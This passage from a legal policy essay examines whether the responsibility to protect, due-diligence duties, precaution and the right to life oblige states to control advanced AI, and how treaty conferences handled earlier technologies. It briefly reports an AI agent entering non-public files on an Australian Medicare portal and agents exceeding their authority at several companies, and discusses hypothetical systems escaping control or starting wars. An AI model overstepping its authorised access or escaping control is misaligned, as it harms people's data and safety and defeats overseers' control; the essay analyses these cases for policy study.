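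The best reply is that sovereignty as responsibility has always covered more than a state's own people. Cunliffe, a scholar of international relations, says the doctrine gives each state one responsibility to its citizens and another to the wider society of states. Thakur (2024) also writes that sovereignty carries both domestic and international responsibilities. But in Cunliffe's account, the outward responsibility is to keep suffering at home from spilling over and threatening international peace. That fits refugees or a spreading war better than a well-run country that exports a dangerous product.

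A state's existing duty to protect its own population already covers the worst cases. An AI system that could kill people everywhere could also kill people in the host state, so a government that permits it is failing its own population. The duty does not cover a system that is dangerous only abroad, such as one that attacks another country's power grid. For such cases, states would have to agree to a wider duty or rely on the general law on cross-border harm.

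Timing is another difficulty, because R2P responds to atrocities that are happening or about to happen, while the harm from advanced AI may never occur and may be impossible to undo if it does. Some of this harm would be what the Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017) calls existential, meaning it could permanently limit humanity's chance to flourish. The Commission's duty to rebuild would be no use after such a disaster.

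R2P's defenders can answer that prevention was always supposed to come first. In July 2026, the Secretary-General's chief of staff told the General Assembly to "act before warning signs become mass graves". Libya also showed that the Security Council would authorise force before a massacre. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden go further, arguing that states must act on AI even though scientists have no consensus on the nature of the threat.

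These are good arguments for regulating early, but weaker ones for coercion. People who warn of atrocities can draw on past cases, which show, for example, that hate speech and discriminatory laws often precede mass violence. There is no comparable record of AI catastrophes to check a warning against. A state that acts on a mistaken warning loses some time and money if it only tests a harmless system, but it kills people needlessly if it attacks another country.

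The final mismatch is that people commit the four crimes deliberately, whereas an AI disaster could happen even if everyone involved wanted to avoid it.

In a partial reply, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue that developers cannot use a system's unpredictability as an excuse, since they know when they design it that it is too complex to predict. Developers who go ahead despite a grave risk should, they argue, bear greater responsibility. Most legal systems treat recklessness similarly, and the argument extends to a government that reads the warnings and approves the work. But it shows only that the government is to blame. It does not make a training run an attack on civilians, so the run still falls outside the 2005 list of crimes.

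A second, narrower reply is that, under R2P's wording, other states respond when a government fails to protect people, and a government can fail through weakness or neglect without wanting anyone to die. The crimes themselves require intent, but the perpetrator may be a militia rather than the government. An AI version of R2P could keep failure to protect as the trigger and replace the list of crimes with a category of harm. Governments would have to endorse that separately as a new commitment.

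Some AI harm would be intentional. Draper (2020), in *Optimising Peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, worries about a state using a superintelligent system to wage war for global domination, and about a system starting a war on its own behalf. R2P as it stands would apply if a government used AI to massacre civilians, but it would not clearly apply if a system acted without orders, however many people died.

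### An intrusion in Australia

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The case is useful because the harm crossed a border, unlike in the break-in at Hugging Face a month later. It also falls far below the threshold for collective action under R2P.

The Commission's six tests were meant for military force, and the incident fails the test of just cause because access to files is not large-scale loss of life. It also fails the test of last resort, because Australia could complain to OpenAI, raise the matter with Washington or use its own regulators and courts. A proportionate response would be to demand a full account of what the agent did and changes to stop it happening again, which would not require the Security Council's authority. Australia would probably pass the tests of right intention and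 reasonable prospects, since it would be protecting its residents and could expect an ally to listen.

The incident would not justify force in self-defence either. *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies* (Terranova, 2023) gives examples of cyber operations that most states would treat as an armed attack. These operations cause significant damage to property, serious injury or deaths, whereas reading files causes none of these harms.

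Pillars one and two are more relevant. The United States would have to ensure that companies on its territory could contain their agents, and Australia would have to secure the portal. The two governments would share evidence about how the agent got in. But the 2005 text does not cover US duties to Australians, so even this small case would require extending the responsibility to people abroad.

Incidents like this could also serve as early warnings. Standart reports that cases of agents exceeding their authority had become more frequent by September 2026, including at Anthropic and the Chinese company Alibaba. If a host state repeatedly learned of such cases and still did nothing about containment, its failure would become easier to prove. Many minor intrusions could be evidence that the state was unprepared for something worse, though they would not add up to a mass atrocity.

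### A training run that the host permits

Suppose a company starts training a much more capable system. Evaluators from several countries get full access and report that it could escape the company's control and kill most of humanity. The host government reads the report and lets the training continue. Other governments then ask the Security Council to stop the training, by force if necessary.

This case could pass the test of right intention if the other governments showed that they were not trying to hold back a competitor. The best evidence would be that they had stopped comparable work at home. The case could pass the test of last resort once they had tried persuasion, offered joint testing and considered sanctions. They would not have to wait for each measure to fail, which matters when a training run might finish before sanctions have any effect.

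Proportional means are also possible, at least in principle, because the aim would be to interrupt one project, and cutting off its chips or electricity would do less damage than a wider military campaign. But whether force would have reasonable prospects depends heavily on the host country. An attack on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a war that kills millions, and it might not stop the project if the developer had copied the system elsewhere. Draper regards a pre-emptive war against an emerging superintelligence as a danger in its own right, and he wants his peace treaty to prevent one. Force would be more likely to succeed against a small state that depends on foreign chips, but less likely to be necessary.

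Right authority is the easiest test to apply. The Security Council will not authorise action against a host state that has a veto or is protected by a state that has one, and it could act against any other host under its ordinary powers, without R2P.

That leaves just cause, which depends on how likely the catastrophe is. The host's neglect would count, and the hypothetical run clearly meets the Commission's requirement of scale. But the Commission also required that the deaths be imminently likely, and the evaluators and the host government will disagree about whether they are.

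Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. That is a personal estimate for the whole field. If, for illustration, the risk over the decade were exactly 10% and came equally from a hundred separate training runs, each run would have about a one in a thousand chance of causing the catastrophe. So someone who accepts an alarming estimate for the decade might still not think that disaster from a particular run is likely, let alone imminent.

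Multiplying the probability of a catastrophe by the number of deaths would justify almost any intervention. One chance in a thousand of killing eight billion people is equivalent, on average, to eight million deaths, far more than in most of the atrocities that R2P was meant to stop. But even one chance in a million is equivalent to 8,000 deaths, about the toll of the massacre at Srebrenica, and no evaluator can tell a risk of one in a million from a risk of zero for a system that nobody has built before. A government could therefore claim just cause against any rival with a large AI project.

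The Commission's word "likely" protects against such claims, but if states wait until a catastrophe is more likely than not, they will have accepted risks that no government would tolerate from a nuclear power station. A reasonable compromise is to let the required probability rise with the severity of the response. One chance in a thousand of human extinction would be ample reason to demand a pause and an independent review, which would delay the company by some months, but a poor reason to bomb a data centre. The 2005 text already has some of this gradation, since it separates peaceful means from force.

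Even the compromise requires someone to estimate the probability. The host would have its own experts and could fairly object that evaluators from rival countries had an interest in the answer. Feinstein and Slaughter would have moved the burden of proof to the suspected government, but after Iraq few states would accept that. A standing body with members from many countries would be more likely to be believed. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the loss of human control shortly before Guterres's speech, according to ITWeb. Judging one company's unfinished system would be harder and would require access to it.

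### What smaller states have to fear

Smaller states have reason to suspect that a duty of this kind would give strong countries another licence to interfere. The "unwilling or unable" doctrine, which Terranova examines, shows how this might happen. Some states claim they may use force against an armed group in another country, without that country's consent, if its government is unwilling or unable to deal with the threat. By her account, South Africa relied on this reasoning, openly or implicitly, to justify action in Zambia in 1980, as did Israel in Lebanon, Turkey in Iraq and the United States when it killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan in 2011.

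Terranova predicts that armed groups will use AI in attacks and that the least developed countries will be least able to stop them. A lack of resources is one accepted sign that a state is "unable", so the poorest countries would be the most exposed to foreign force. She would prefer to remove the word "unable" from the doctrine. She would also regulate AI more strictly and invest in defences against it.

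Unlike R2P, the doctrine concerns self-defence and does not require the Security Council's approval. But the Commission also spoke of states that were "unable or unwilling", so the warning applies to R2P too. An AI version of R2P should offer help to governments that are unable to halt a dangerous project and reserve collective action for those that could halt it but choose not to.

That would still leave an inequality. The most dangerous projects are likely to be in powerful countries that can block any action against them, while a small country that hosts a foreign company's data centre has no veto. Miotti mentions a large data centre in the United Arab Emirates whose construction researchers followed on freely available satellite images. A strict rule might apply only to places like that. Governments already complain about selective use of R2P. In July 2026, 20 speakers representing 68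 states raised double standards, mostly over Gaza. A year earlier, Guterres had said that double standards were undermining responses to atrocities (UN News, 2025).

But smaller states would also be badly exposed without such a duty. Their people face the same risks from advanced AI as everyone else but can't vote in the countries that decide how much risk to take. Terranova's prediction supports this argument as much as it supports the fear of interference, because the countries least able to repel an AI-enabled attack would gain the most if host states prevented it. Guterres told the General Assembly that the new power was highly concentrated and affected everyone, so no country could govern it alone.

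Smaller states could accept pillars one and two with little risk. If duties grew with a state's AI capabilities, as Guterres's appeal implies, a country with no frontier developer would owe little and could claim warnings, help after an incident and an explanation from the host state. Smaller states' interests in pillar three are mixed. A small state might want collective action against a reckless superpower, but under the present rules such action is much more likely to target the small state than to restrain a superpower.

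## Does international law already oblige states to prevent harm from AI?

International law already requires a state to take reasonable care that activities on its territory do not seriously harm other countries. This duty covers what private companies do, and it binds even states that have not signed a treaty accepting it. It gives people abroad some protection that R2P does not, because R2P focuses on a state's own population. But no international court has yet applied the duty to advanced AI, and governments have a lot of room to decide how much care is enough.

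### From a smelter to a pulp mill

The duty comes from customary international law rather than from a treaty. An early statement of it came in a 1941 arbitration over a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose fumes had damaged crops and trees in the United States. The tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another country. The injury had to be serious and the evidence "clear and convincing". A private company ran the smelter, but the tribunal held Canada responsible for the damage.

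In 1949 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court for disputes between states, applied a similar idea to sea mines rather than pollution. British warships had hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors had died. The Court held Albania responsible, without finding that it had laid the mines, because the government must have known about them and had warned no one. The Court said that no state may knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states.

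In 2010, the Court ruled on a pulp mill that Uruguay had authorised on the river it shares with Argentina. It said that a state must "use all the means at its disposal" to avoid significant damage to another state's environment, and that a state fails to take due care if it authorises a risky project without first assessing its effects across the border. The Court agreed with Argentina that Uruguay had not informed the two countries' joint river commission in time, but it did not find that the mill had unlawfully polluted the river, and the mill kept running.

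The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the duty in more detail in its 2001 draft articles on preventing cross-border harm from hazardous activities. The articles concern activities that are lawful in themselves, as AI development is. They also cover risks that are unlikely to materialize but would be disastrous if they did, and many people see losing control of an AI system as such a risk. But the harm must result from the activity's physical consequences. An AI agent that shut down a foreign power grid might meet that condition, while one that only copied files probably would not. States have not turned the articles into a treaty.

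### What due diligence demands

This duty requires due diligence, which means taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. A state does not break it just because harm occurs. The ICJ explained this standard in 2007, when it ruled that Serbia had failed in its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica. The court said a state must use all the means reasonably available to it to prevent genocide, though it is not required to succeed.

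The United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), which deals with climate change, contains the Court's fullest account of due diligence. Under it, a state must actively seek the scientific information it needs to judge a risk. This closes a loophole that the word "knowingly" might have left open, since a government that never asked a developer for its safety test results could not easily plead ignorance of them.

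States must take more care when harm is more probable or more serious. The Court also expects more of a state with money, expertise and working institutions, and accepts that a state without the means to understand the evidence may not be at fault. The United States and China would have to meet the highest standard. This approach is more lenient towards poorer countries than the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, under which a state's weakness can expose it to the use of force by other states.

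Reasonable steps include laws, administrative procedures and enforcement, and they must cover private operators as well as public ones. A state should also use readily available technology that reduces the risk. It must assess any project that could do significant harm abroad before the project goes ahead, though each state largely decides what the assessment contains. The host state must also notify and consult other states if they need to know about a risk so that all can agree on suitable precautions. If evaluators told a government that an AI system on its territory could escape control, it would struggle to justify keeping this from other states.

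To show that the United States had broken the duty in the case of the OpenAI agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal, Australia would need evidence that the US government knew, or should have known, that such agents could break out of their tests. It would also need evidence that the US government had still not taken reasonable steps to make companies contain them, and it would have to argue that access to non-public files was significant harm.

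### What the climate opinion adds

Small island states led the campaign for the International Court of Justice's 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, and the General Assembly requested it. Simmons & Simmons' *The ICJ's Climate Change Advisory Opinion* (2025) describes the opinion as authoritative but non-binding guidance. The judges were unanimous, as they had been in only four earlier advisory opinions in nearly 80 years, according to the American Society of International Law.

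The Court held that the duty to prevent harm covers the climate, even though the damage comes from the combined emissions of many states over many years. It rejected some governments' argument that the duty covered only direct damage from one country to another, like the fumes from Trail. It called the standard of due diligence for the climate "stringent". It also rejected the argument that the climate treaties had replaced customary law, so a state that stays outside those treaties still has duties.

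The Court also held that states owe these duties to the international community as a whole. Lawyers call them obligations *erga omnes* ("towards all"). Even a state that has suffered no damage can hold a violator responsible. It can demand that the violator stop, promise not to repeat the breach and compensate the victims, but it can't claim compensation for itself. If the same held for AI, a small country with no AI industry could bring a claim against a reckless host state before anyone had been hurt.

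It is not clear that the same holds for AI, because the Court was discussing environmental damage and most of the harm that people fear from AI is not environmental. The Corfu Channel ruling is a better basis for such cases because it concerns the rights of other states in general. The Court also based the duty owed to all states on their common interest in shared parts of the environment, such as the atmosphere and the high seas. States surely have at least as strong a common interest in human survival, so it is reasonable to extend the duty to threats to survival, but a court would have to do so.

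The strictness of the standard is harder to apply to AI. The Court relied on reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and described the risk to the climate as "indisputably established". A&O Shearman's *The ICJ and the climate crisis* quotes the Court calling climate change an "existential problem of planetary proportions". People who warn about AI use similar words, but they can't point to similar agreement among scientists. A court could still demand great care from host states because the possible harm is so serious, but it would have to explain how it had weighed a danger of unknown probability.

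### The case built on precaution and the right to life

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, which appeared in the Michigan Journal of International Law, tries to answer that difficulty. Its authors are three law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, and their argument runs as follows:

1. Many experts believe that advanced AI could cause human extinction. They disagree about the probability, but it is not zero.
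2. Under the precautionary principle, a lack of full scientific certainty does not excuse inaction against a threat of serious or irreversible harm.
3. This principle is part of general international law and applies beyond the environment.
4. Under the right to life, states must protect people from foreseeable threats, including threats from private companies, and courts have interpreted this duty in a precautionary way.
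5. States are therefore already obliged to regulate the development of AI.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden distinguish risks that scientists agree exist, risks that scientists accept as possible but can't quantify, and threats whose existence scientists dispute. They put extinction from AI in the last group and, without trying to estimate its probability, argue that precaution is meant for such cases too. They compare AI to climate change in 1991, when the science was less settled and Vanuatu's ambassador told negotiators that small islands could not wait for proof because "the proof, we fear, will kill us."

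The phrase "not zero" is the argument's weak point, because nobody can prove that a new technology carries zero risk. The argument depends on the fact that many well-informed people find this particular danger plausible. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* cites a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea used a better threshold in a 2011 opinion on seabed mining. It held that a state fails to exercise due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". The ICJ adopted that wording in 2025, after the article came out, and the evidence on AI arguably meets that threshold.

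The article draws on UN and regional human rights law on the right to life. States must not take life arbitrarily and must act to prevent deaths. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, says the duty to prevent deaths covers "reasonably foreseeable threats". The duty can apply even when no human is behind the threat. The European Court of Human Rights has applied it to natural disasters, and to dangerous activities such as a waste site and a reservoir near homes.

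The waste site case, from Turkey, is a useful comparison for AI. In 1993, methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people who lived beside it. Two years earlier, an expert report had warned the authorities of this danger, but they had not acted. A government that ignored its evaluators' warning about an AI system would be in much the same position. The comparison is limited, however, because the Turkish authorities had a specific warning about a familiar hazard, and the court ruled only after people had died.

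Other cases give the argument less support. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden cite a complaint by Torres Strait Islanders about rising seas, a threat that lay 10 to 15 years ahead. The Committee considered the threat but did not find that Australia had violated the right to life, because it thought Australia still had time to protect the islands. It found violations only of the islanders' rights to their homes, family life and culture. The European Court has sometimes required a more definite danger. In 1997, it rejected a complaint by people living near a Swiss nuclear power station because they had not shown that the danger to them was specific and imminent, although that case was about access to a court. The law may well require governments to look into a distant threat from AI, but a court is less likely to find a violation while there is still time to act.

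Druzin, Boute and Ramsden say that states must keep assessing the risk, set up a legal framework that covers licensing, operation, security and supervision, and cooperate with other states. For the duty to cooperate, the article relies on a 2001 dispute over a British nuclear fuel plant, in which the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ordered Ireland and the United Kingdom to exchange information about the risks. The article otherwise deliberately leaves the form of regulation open.

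The article suggests that governments should keep AI products off the market until people fully understand their possible harmful effects. Developers would then have to prove that a system is safe, which makes some sense because they hold most of the evidence. But nobody fully understands any of today's leading models, so the rule would effectively ban new ones. The article concedes that reversing the burden of proof does not yet have enough international support, and the ICJ declined to reverse it in the pulp mill case.

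### Does the right to life protect foreigners?

The right to life has a limitation similar to R2P's when applied to advanced AI. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights obliges each state to protect people "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The ICJ has read this to include people abroad when the state exercises jurisdiction there, for example by occupying foreign territory. An American company's AI agent on an Australian computer does not put Australians under American jurisdiction in any ordinary sense.

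*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* relies on a wider reading. In a 2017 opinion on the environment, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights said that a state can be responsible for significant damage to people abroad if the activity that caused it originated on its territory. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden think that this clearly extends to AI. Other courts have been more cautious. In 2024, the European Court of Human Rights refused to let young people in Portugal sue 32 other countries over climate change, because the applicants were not within those countries' jurisdiction. In 2025, the ICJ said that it did not need to decide when a state exercises jurisdiction abroad.

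The right to life therefore gives the strongest claim to people inside the host state. Americans, for example, have a stronger claim than Australians to protection from an American AI system. Foreigners' best claim is through their own governments, under the duty to prevent cross-border harm.

### How much can precaution support?

States have written precaution into many treaties, including those on climate change, the ozone layer and biological diversity. Its status outside treaties is less certain. In 2006, a World Trade Organization panel hearing a dispute over genetically modified products noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of law. In 2011, the law of the sea tribunal saw only "a trend" in that direction. Some scholars think precaution is already customary law, while others think it applies only to the environment. Druzin,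 Boute and Ramsden report these doubts, mostly in their footnotes, but side with the broader view.

The ICJ's 2025 opinion partly supports them. The Court said that precaution guides the interpretation of other rules and helps determine how much care a state owes under its duty to prevent harm, but did not treat it as an independent source of duties. This is nearly enough for advocates of AI regulation, since a government that ignores a plausible danger would already be failing to exercise due diligence. But they can't rely on precaution alone if no duty to prevent harm applies.

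Critics have also long objected that precaution gives contradictory guidance. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argued in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear* that the principle can be paralysing, because acting and not acting both carry risks. If AI speeds up the discovery of medicines, slowing it down could also cause deaths. Both sides can therefore appeal to the right to life. UNESCO, for instance, has encouraged governments to use AI to protect that right by fighting disease. John McGinnis, another legal scholar, argues that governments should wait until they know more before regulating to prevent extinction, because experts disagree about that risk while AI's benefits are certain.

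In reply, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden point out that Sunstein makes an exception for catastrophes. When nobody can put a probability on a disaster, he favours a large margin of safety and wants governments to choose the cheapest measures that provide it. Delaying a medicine is also less serious than extinction, because people can still develop the medicine later but cannot undo extinction. The harm from delay still counts, however, because patients die in the meantime.

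The exception strongly supports inexpensive measures such as independent testing, secure facilities and incident reports, which would barely delay useful products. Its support for stopping AI development altogether is much weaker, because the benefits lost would be large and no one can say how much risk a halt would avert.

### What a treaty could add

The most important gap is the lack of an agreed standard of care. One host government might require independent tests before a dangerous training run while another accepts the company's word, and both could claim to have taken reasonable steps. The Court accepted that non-binding norms and some COP decisions can provide standards for due diligence, but AI has no COP. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention, the first binding treaty on AI, requires its members to assess whether some uses of AI need a ban or a moratorium. According to *Confronting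 Catastrophic Risk*, it does not specifically address extinction. A treaty could specify which systems need a licence, what the tests must cover and when other governments must be told the results, so that a court could compare a state's conduct with an agreed text.

The Court explained that a state is responsible for its own failure to regulate a company, so the company's conduct need not be attributed to the state. This matters for AI because international law holds states responsible only for their own conduct, OpenAI is not part of the US government, and human rights law does not bind companies directly. Difficulties would remain if several countries were involved, for instance if a company in one country trained a system in a second and a customer in a third used it to attack a fourth. The injured state may pursue each government that failed in its duty, but each could say that another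 was better placed to act. A treaty could settle in advance which of them must license and supervise the work.

A state can also be responsible without proof that it caused damage. But a victim who wants compensation must show "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the state's breach and the injury. In one respect, causation should be easier to prove for AI than for the climate, since investigators may be able to trace an intrusion to a single developer. But the developer and the host government will usually hold the best evidence, and the victim must also show that proper regulation would have prevented or reduced the injury. A treaty could oblige members to preserve records and share them after an incident. It could also make developers or host states pay for certain kinds of damage without proof of fault.

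These obligations are of little use to an injured state unless a court can hear its case. The ICJ can decide a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, during a case brought by Nicaragua, and China has not given one. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden see human rights bodies as a way around this problem, since many can already hear complaints. But China has never ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and the United States has ratified it without letting individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee. Neither country is subject to the European or Inter-American human rights courts. The approach is more promising in Europe, since the European Court has jurisdiction over the United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind is based.

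A treaty could give a court or an arbitration tribunal jurisdiction over every state that joined. This gap is the hardest to fill because the states that host AI companies, whose consent matters most, also have the most to lose by consenting. The General Assembly could still ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion on AI, as it did on climate change, and this would not require any host state's consent. The opinion would not be binding, but it could establish whether the duty to prevent harm covers AI and how strict that duty is. That would help governments without AI companies in any treaty negotiations, since they could argue that the host states already owed them safety rules.

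## How have conferences of parties dealt with other new technologies?

Conferences of the parties (COPs) have often responded quickly to new technologies, sometimes before anyone had used them, but most of these responses were non-binding. Binding rules have usually taken much longer, and some have never taken effect. COPs have moved faster when a treaty's members had agreed in advance to an easier way of changing the rules.

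### From an agenda item to a binding rule

A COP takes up a technology when a party proposes it for the agenda or one of the treaty's scientific bodies reports on it. Delegates prepare a draft, with square brackets around any words that governments dispute, and then meet in smaller groups to agree on the disputed wording. The text then goes to the plenary, the meeting of all the parties, where the president asks for objections. If no one objects, the plenary adopts the text.

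What the text obliges states to do depends on its legal form:

| Form | Whom it binds | When it takes effect | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Usually nobody, though it can guide how parties apply the treaty | At once | The biodiversity COP's 2010 decision on geoengineering |
| Amendment to the treaty | Only the states that ratify it | After enough parties have ratified, often two-thirds or three-quarters | The London Protocol's 2013 amendment on marine geoengineering |
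| Change to an annex, with an opt-out | Every party that does not opt out in time | After a fixed period, often a few months | The London Protocol's 2006 change on storing carbon dioxide under the seabed |
| Adjustment under the Montreal Protocol | Every party, including any that voted against it | Six months after the parties receive formal notice | The faster phase-outs of ozone-depleting chemicals agreed in 1990 and 1992 |

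States can save a lot of time by changing a treaty's annex, which is an attached list or technical schedule, instead of one of its articles. In November 2006, the parties to the London Protocol, which controls the dumping of waste at sea, added carbon dioxide stored under the seabed to the annex of materials that governments may license. The change took effect 100 days later. In 2009, they amended an article so that countries could export carbon dioxide for storage under the seabed. This amendment needed acceptance by two-thirds of the parties. Ten years later it was still far short of that, so the parties agreed to let willing states apply it provisionally.

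The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals has an even stronger procedure. Its parties can tighten the limits on any chemical the protocol already controls, and the adjustment binds all of them without ratification or an opt-out. If they try to reach consensus and fail, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds majority that includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the developed ones. They have always reached consensus. They still need an ordinary amendment to control a new chemical, so each government gave up its veto only over how fast the chemicals already covered are phased out.

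### Consensus and voting

Some COPs can vote on matters of substance. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the conference must first seek consensus but can then decide by a two-thirds majority. In June 2018, it voted 82 to 24, despite Russian opposition, to let the convention's secretariat identify who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria.

The climate convention has never had an agreed voting rule. It required the first COP to adopt rules of procedure by consensus, but in Berlin in 1995 the parties could not agree on draft rule 42, which covers voting. They have applied the other draft rules since then, and so take nearly all decisions by consensus, according to Miljö & Utveckling's *Efter Cop31*, a Swedish report. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 20 November 2025* (2025), the presidency of COP30 in Belém, Brazil, proposed that these draft rules continue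 to apply automatically, so that the parties would not have to renew them at every session.

The president of a conference of the parties (COP) decides whether an objection counts, so consensus does not quite require unanimity. In Cancún in 2010, the president of the climate COP declared a package adopted over Bolivia's protests. In 2022, the president of the biodiversity COP did much the same after the Democratic Republic of the Congo objected to a global plan for protecting nature. A president can sometimes overrule a single small delegation, but overruling the European Union or a large group of oil exporters would be much harder.

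The National Herald's *COP31 deadlock renews calls to reform UN climate summit decision-making* quotes Chris Bowen, the Australian minister who co-chaired the talks in November 2026, as saying that "you also need consensus to change consensus". This is true of the rules of procedure, but the convention itself allows parties to adopt an amendment by a three-fourths majority as a last resort. In 2011, Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed an amendment to write voting into the treaty. *The COP we need* (Goodfellow, 2026) reports that COP31 set their proposal aside on its opening day. Even if the amendment passed, it would bind only the states that ratified it, and the states most attached to their veto would have no reason to ratify it.

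### Sterile seeds, fertilised oceans and gene drives

The Convention on Biological Diversity, signed in 1992, has probably dealt with more new technologies than any other treaty with a COP. One of the first was a method of making crops produce sterile seed, which the US Department of Agriculture and a cotton-seed company patented in 1998. Farmers who grew such crops would have had to buy new seed every year. In Nairobi in May 2000, the COP recommended that governments not approve field tests of the seeds until scientific data could justify the tests, or commercial use until they had assessed the effects on ecosystems, livelihoods, food security and health. Australia, Canada and New Zealand later favoured assessing the seeds case by case, but the parties reaffirmed the recommendation in 2006.

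No company has brought the seeds to market, and India and Brazil wrote restrictions into national law. The COP deserves only part of the credit. After protests by farmers, Monsanto, which was then trying to buy the seed company, had already promised in October 1999 not to commercialise the technology. The COP's decision probably made that promise harder to abandon, since governments could point to an international standard.

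Ocean fertilisation means adding iron or other nutrients to the sea so that more plankton grow and absorb carbon dioxide. By 2007, companies hoped to sell carbon credits from it. In Bonn in May 2008, the COP asked parties to prevent ocean fertilisation until there was an adequate scientific basis and a global system of control. It exempted small scientific studies in coastal waters, provided that nobody used them to sell carbon credits.

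The decision had mixed effects. Within a year, a German research ship spread iron over about 300 square kilometres of the Southern Ocean in an experiment with Indian scientists. Germany's environment ministry tried to stop the experiment because of the decision, but the research ministry commissioned reviews of the risks and then let it go ahead. In July 2012, a company working with an Indigenous village in western Canada put about 100 tonnes of iron compounds into the Pacific, hoping to revive salmon stocks and sell carbon credits. Germany, India and Canada are all parties to the convention. But ocean fertilisation never became an industry, and the decision gave investors another reason not to fund it.

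In Nagoya in October 2010, the COP applied the same approach to geoengineering in general. It wanted governments to ensure that "no climate-related geo-engineering activities that may affect biodiversity take place" until there was an adequate scientific basis for them. It again exempted small, controlled experiments. The decision only invited governments to consider this guidance, according to their national circumstances, though newspapers and campaigners called it a moratorium.

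In January 2023, the Mexican government cited the biodiversity convention's moratorium on geoengineering when it announced that it would prohibit solar geoengineering experiments. An American start-up called Make Sunsets had released balloons containing sulphur dioxide in Mexico in 2022, with the aim of reflecting sunlight. The company carried on in the United States, which signed the convention in 1993 but has never ratified it.

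The parties took a more permissive approach to gene drives. A gene drive is a genetic change that most of an animal's offspring inherit, so it can spread through a wild population. Researchers hope to use gene drives against the mosquitoes that carry malaria. Campaigners wanted a moratorium, but several African governments wanted the research to continue. In Sharm el-Sheikh in November 2018, the COP called on governments to consider releasing organisms with engineered gene drives only after a case-by-case risk assessment and with measures in place to manage the risks. It also asked them to seek, where appropriate, the consent of Indigenous peoples and local communities who might be affected.

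The convention also uses a broader term, synthetic biology, for the design and engineering of organisms and their parts. In Montreal in 2022, the COP set up a process for experts to find and assess new developments in this field. In Cali in 2024, it put more emphasis on a plan to help developing countries build expertise and gain access to the technology. Similar demands would arise over AI, because many governments of countries without a frontier developer want a share of the technology as well as protection from it.

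All these decisions rely on governments to carry them out in their own countries. They worked best when a government already wanted to restrict the technology and few people stood to lose money. They may also help a court define due diligence.

### A binding rule that has not taken effect

The London Protocol's parties tried to turn the advice on ocean fertilisation into law. In 2008 they had agreed, in a non-binding resolution, that states should allow it only for legitimate scientific research. After the episode off Canada, they adopted a binding amendment in October 2013. It would require states to prohibit any marine geoengineering technique listed in a new annex unless the annex allowed them to license it. Ocean fertilisation is the only technique listed so far, and states could license it only for research.

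The drafters planned for later inventions. Once the amendment is in force, the parties could add another technique by changing the annex, without a new round of ratifications. But the amendment takes effect only if two-thirds of the protocol's more than 50 parties accept it. By 2025, about half a dozen had done so, all of them European.

Governments have had little reason to ratify the amendment quickly, because ocean fertilisation had lost most of its commercial appeal and ratification takes up time in national legislatures. Meanwhile, companies and researchers have become interested in other techniques, such as making seawater more alkaline so that it absorbs more carbon dioxide. In 2023, the parties could only issue a statement urging states to defer large-scale use of four other types of marine geoengineering. A treaty on AI could have the same problem if its flexible annex depended on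 an amendment that few states ratified.

### Adding nerve agents to a list

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans every toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon. Its schedules list chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection. A state can propose a technical change to the schedules. If the convention's Executive Council recommends the change and no party objects within 90 days, it is approved without a meeting of the full conference. If a party objects, the conference decides.

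In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter with a Novichok nerve agent. The Soviet Union had secretly developed the Novichok agents decades earlier, and they were not on the schedules. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. That October, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of these agents to the schedules. Russia responded with its own proposal, which included carbamates, another group of nerve agents.

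Both proposals went to the conference, which adopted them by consensus on 27 November 2019. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020 and were the first time states had added chemicals to the schedules. The process took about 20 months from the first proposal, which is fast for a binding rule involving bitter rivals. It helped that no government openly defended these weapons and that each side got its own proposal adopted.

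The list was incomplete almost immediately. In August 2020, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related nerve agent that was not on it. The agent was still illegal as a weapon because the convention's general ban covers unlisted chemicals. This kind of general ban is important for AI because developers can change a system faster than diplomats can update a list.

### Autonomous weapons

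The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is the closest existing case to a COP negotiating limits on AI itself. Since 2014, its members have discussed lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human decisions. At their November 2026 conference in Geneva, they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, but they did not commit to binding rules.

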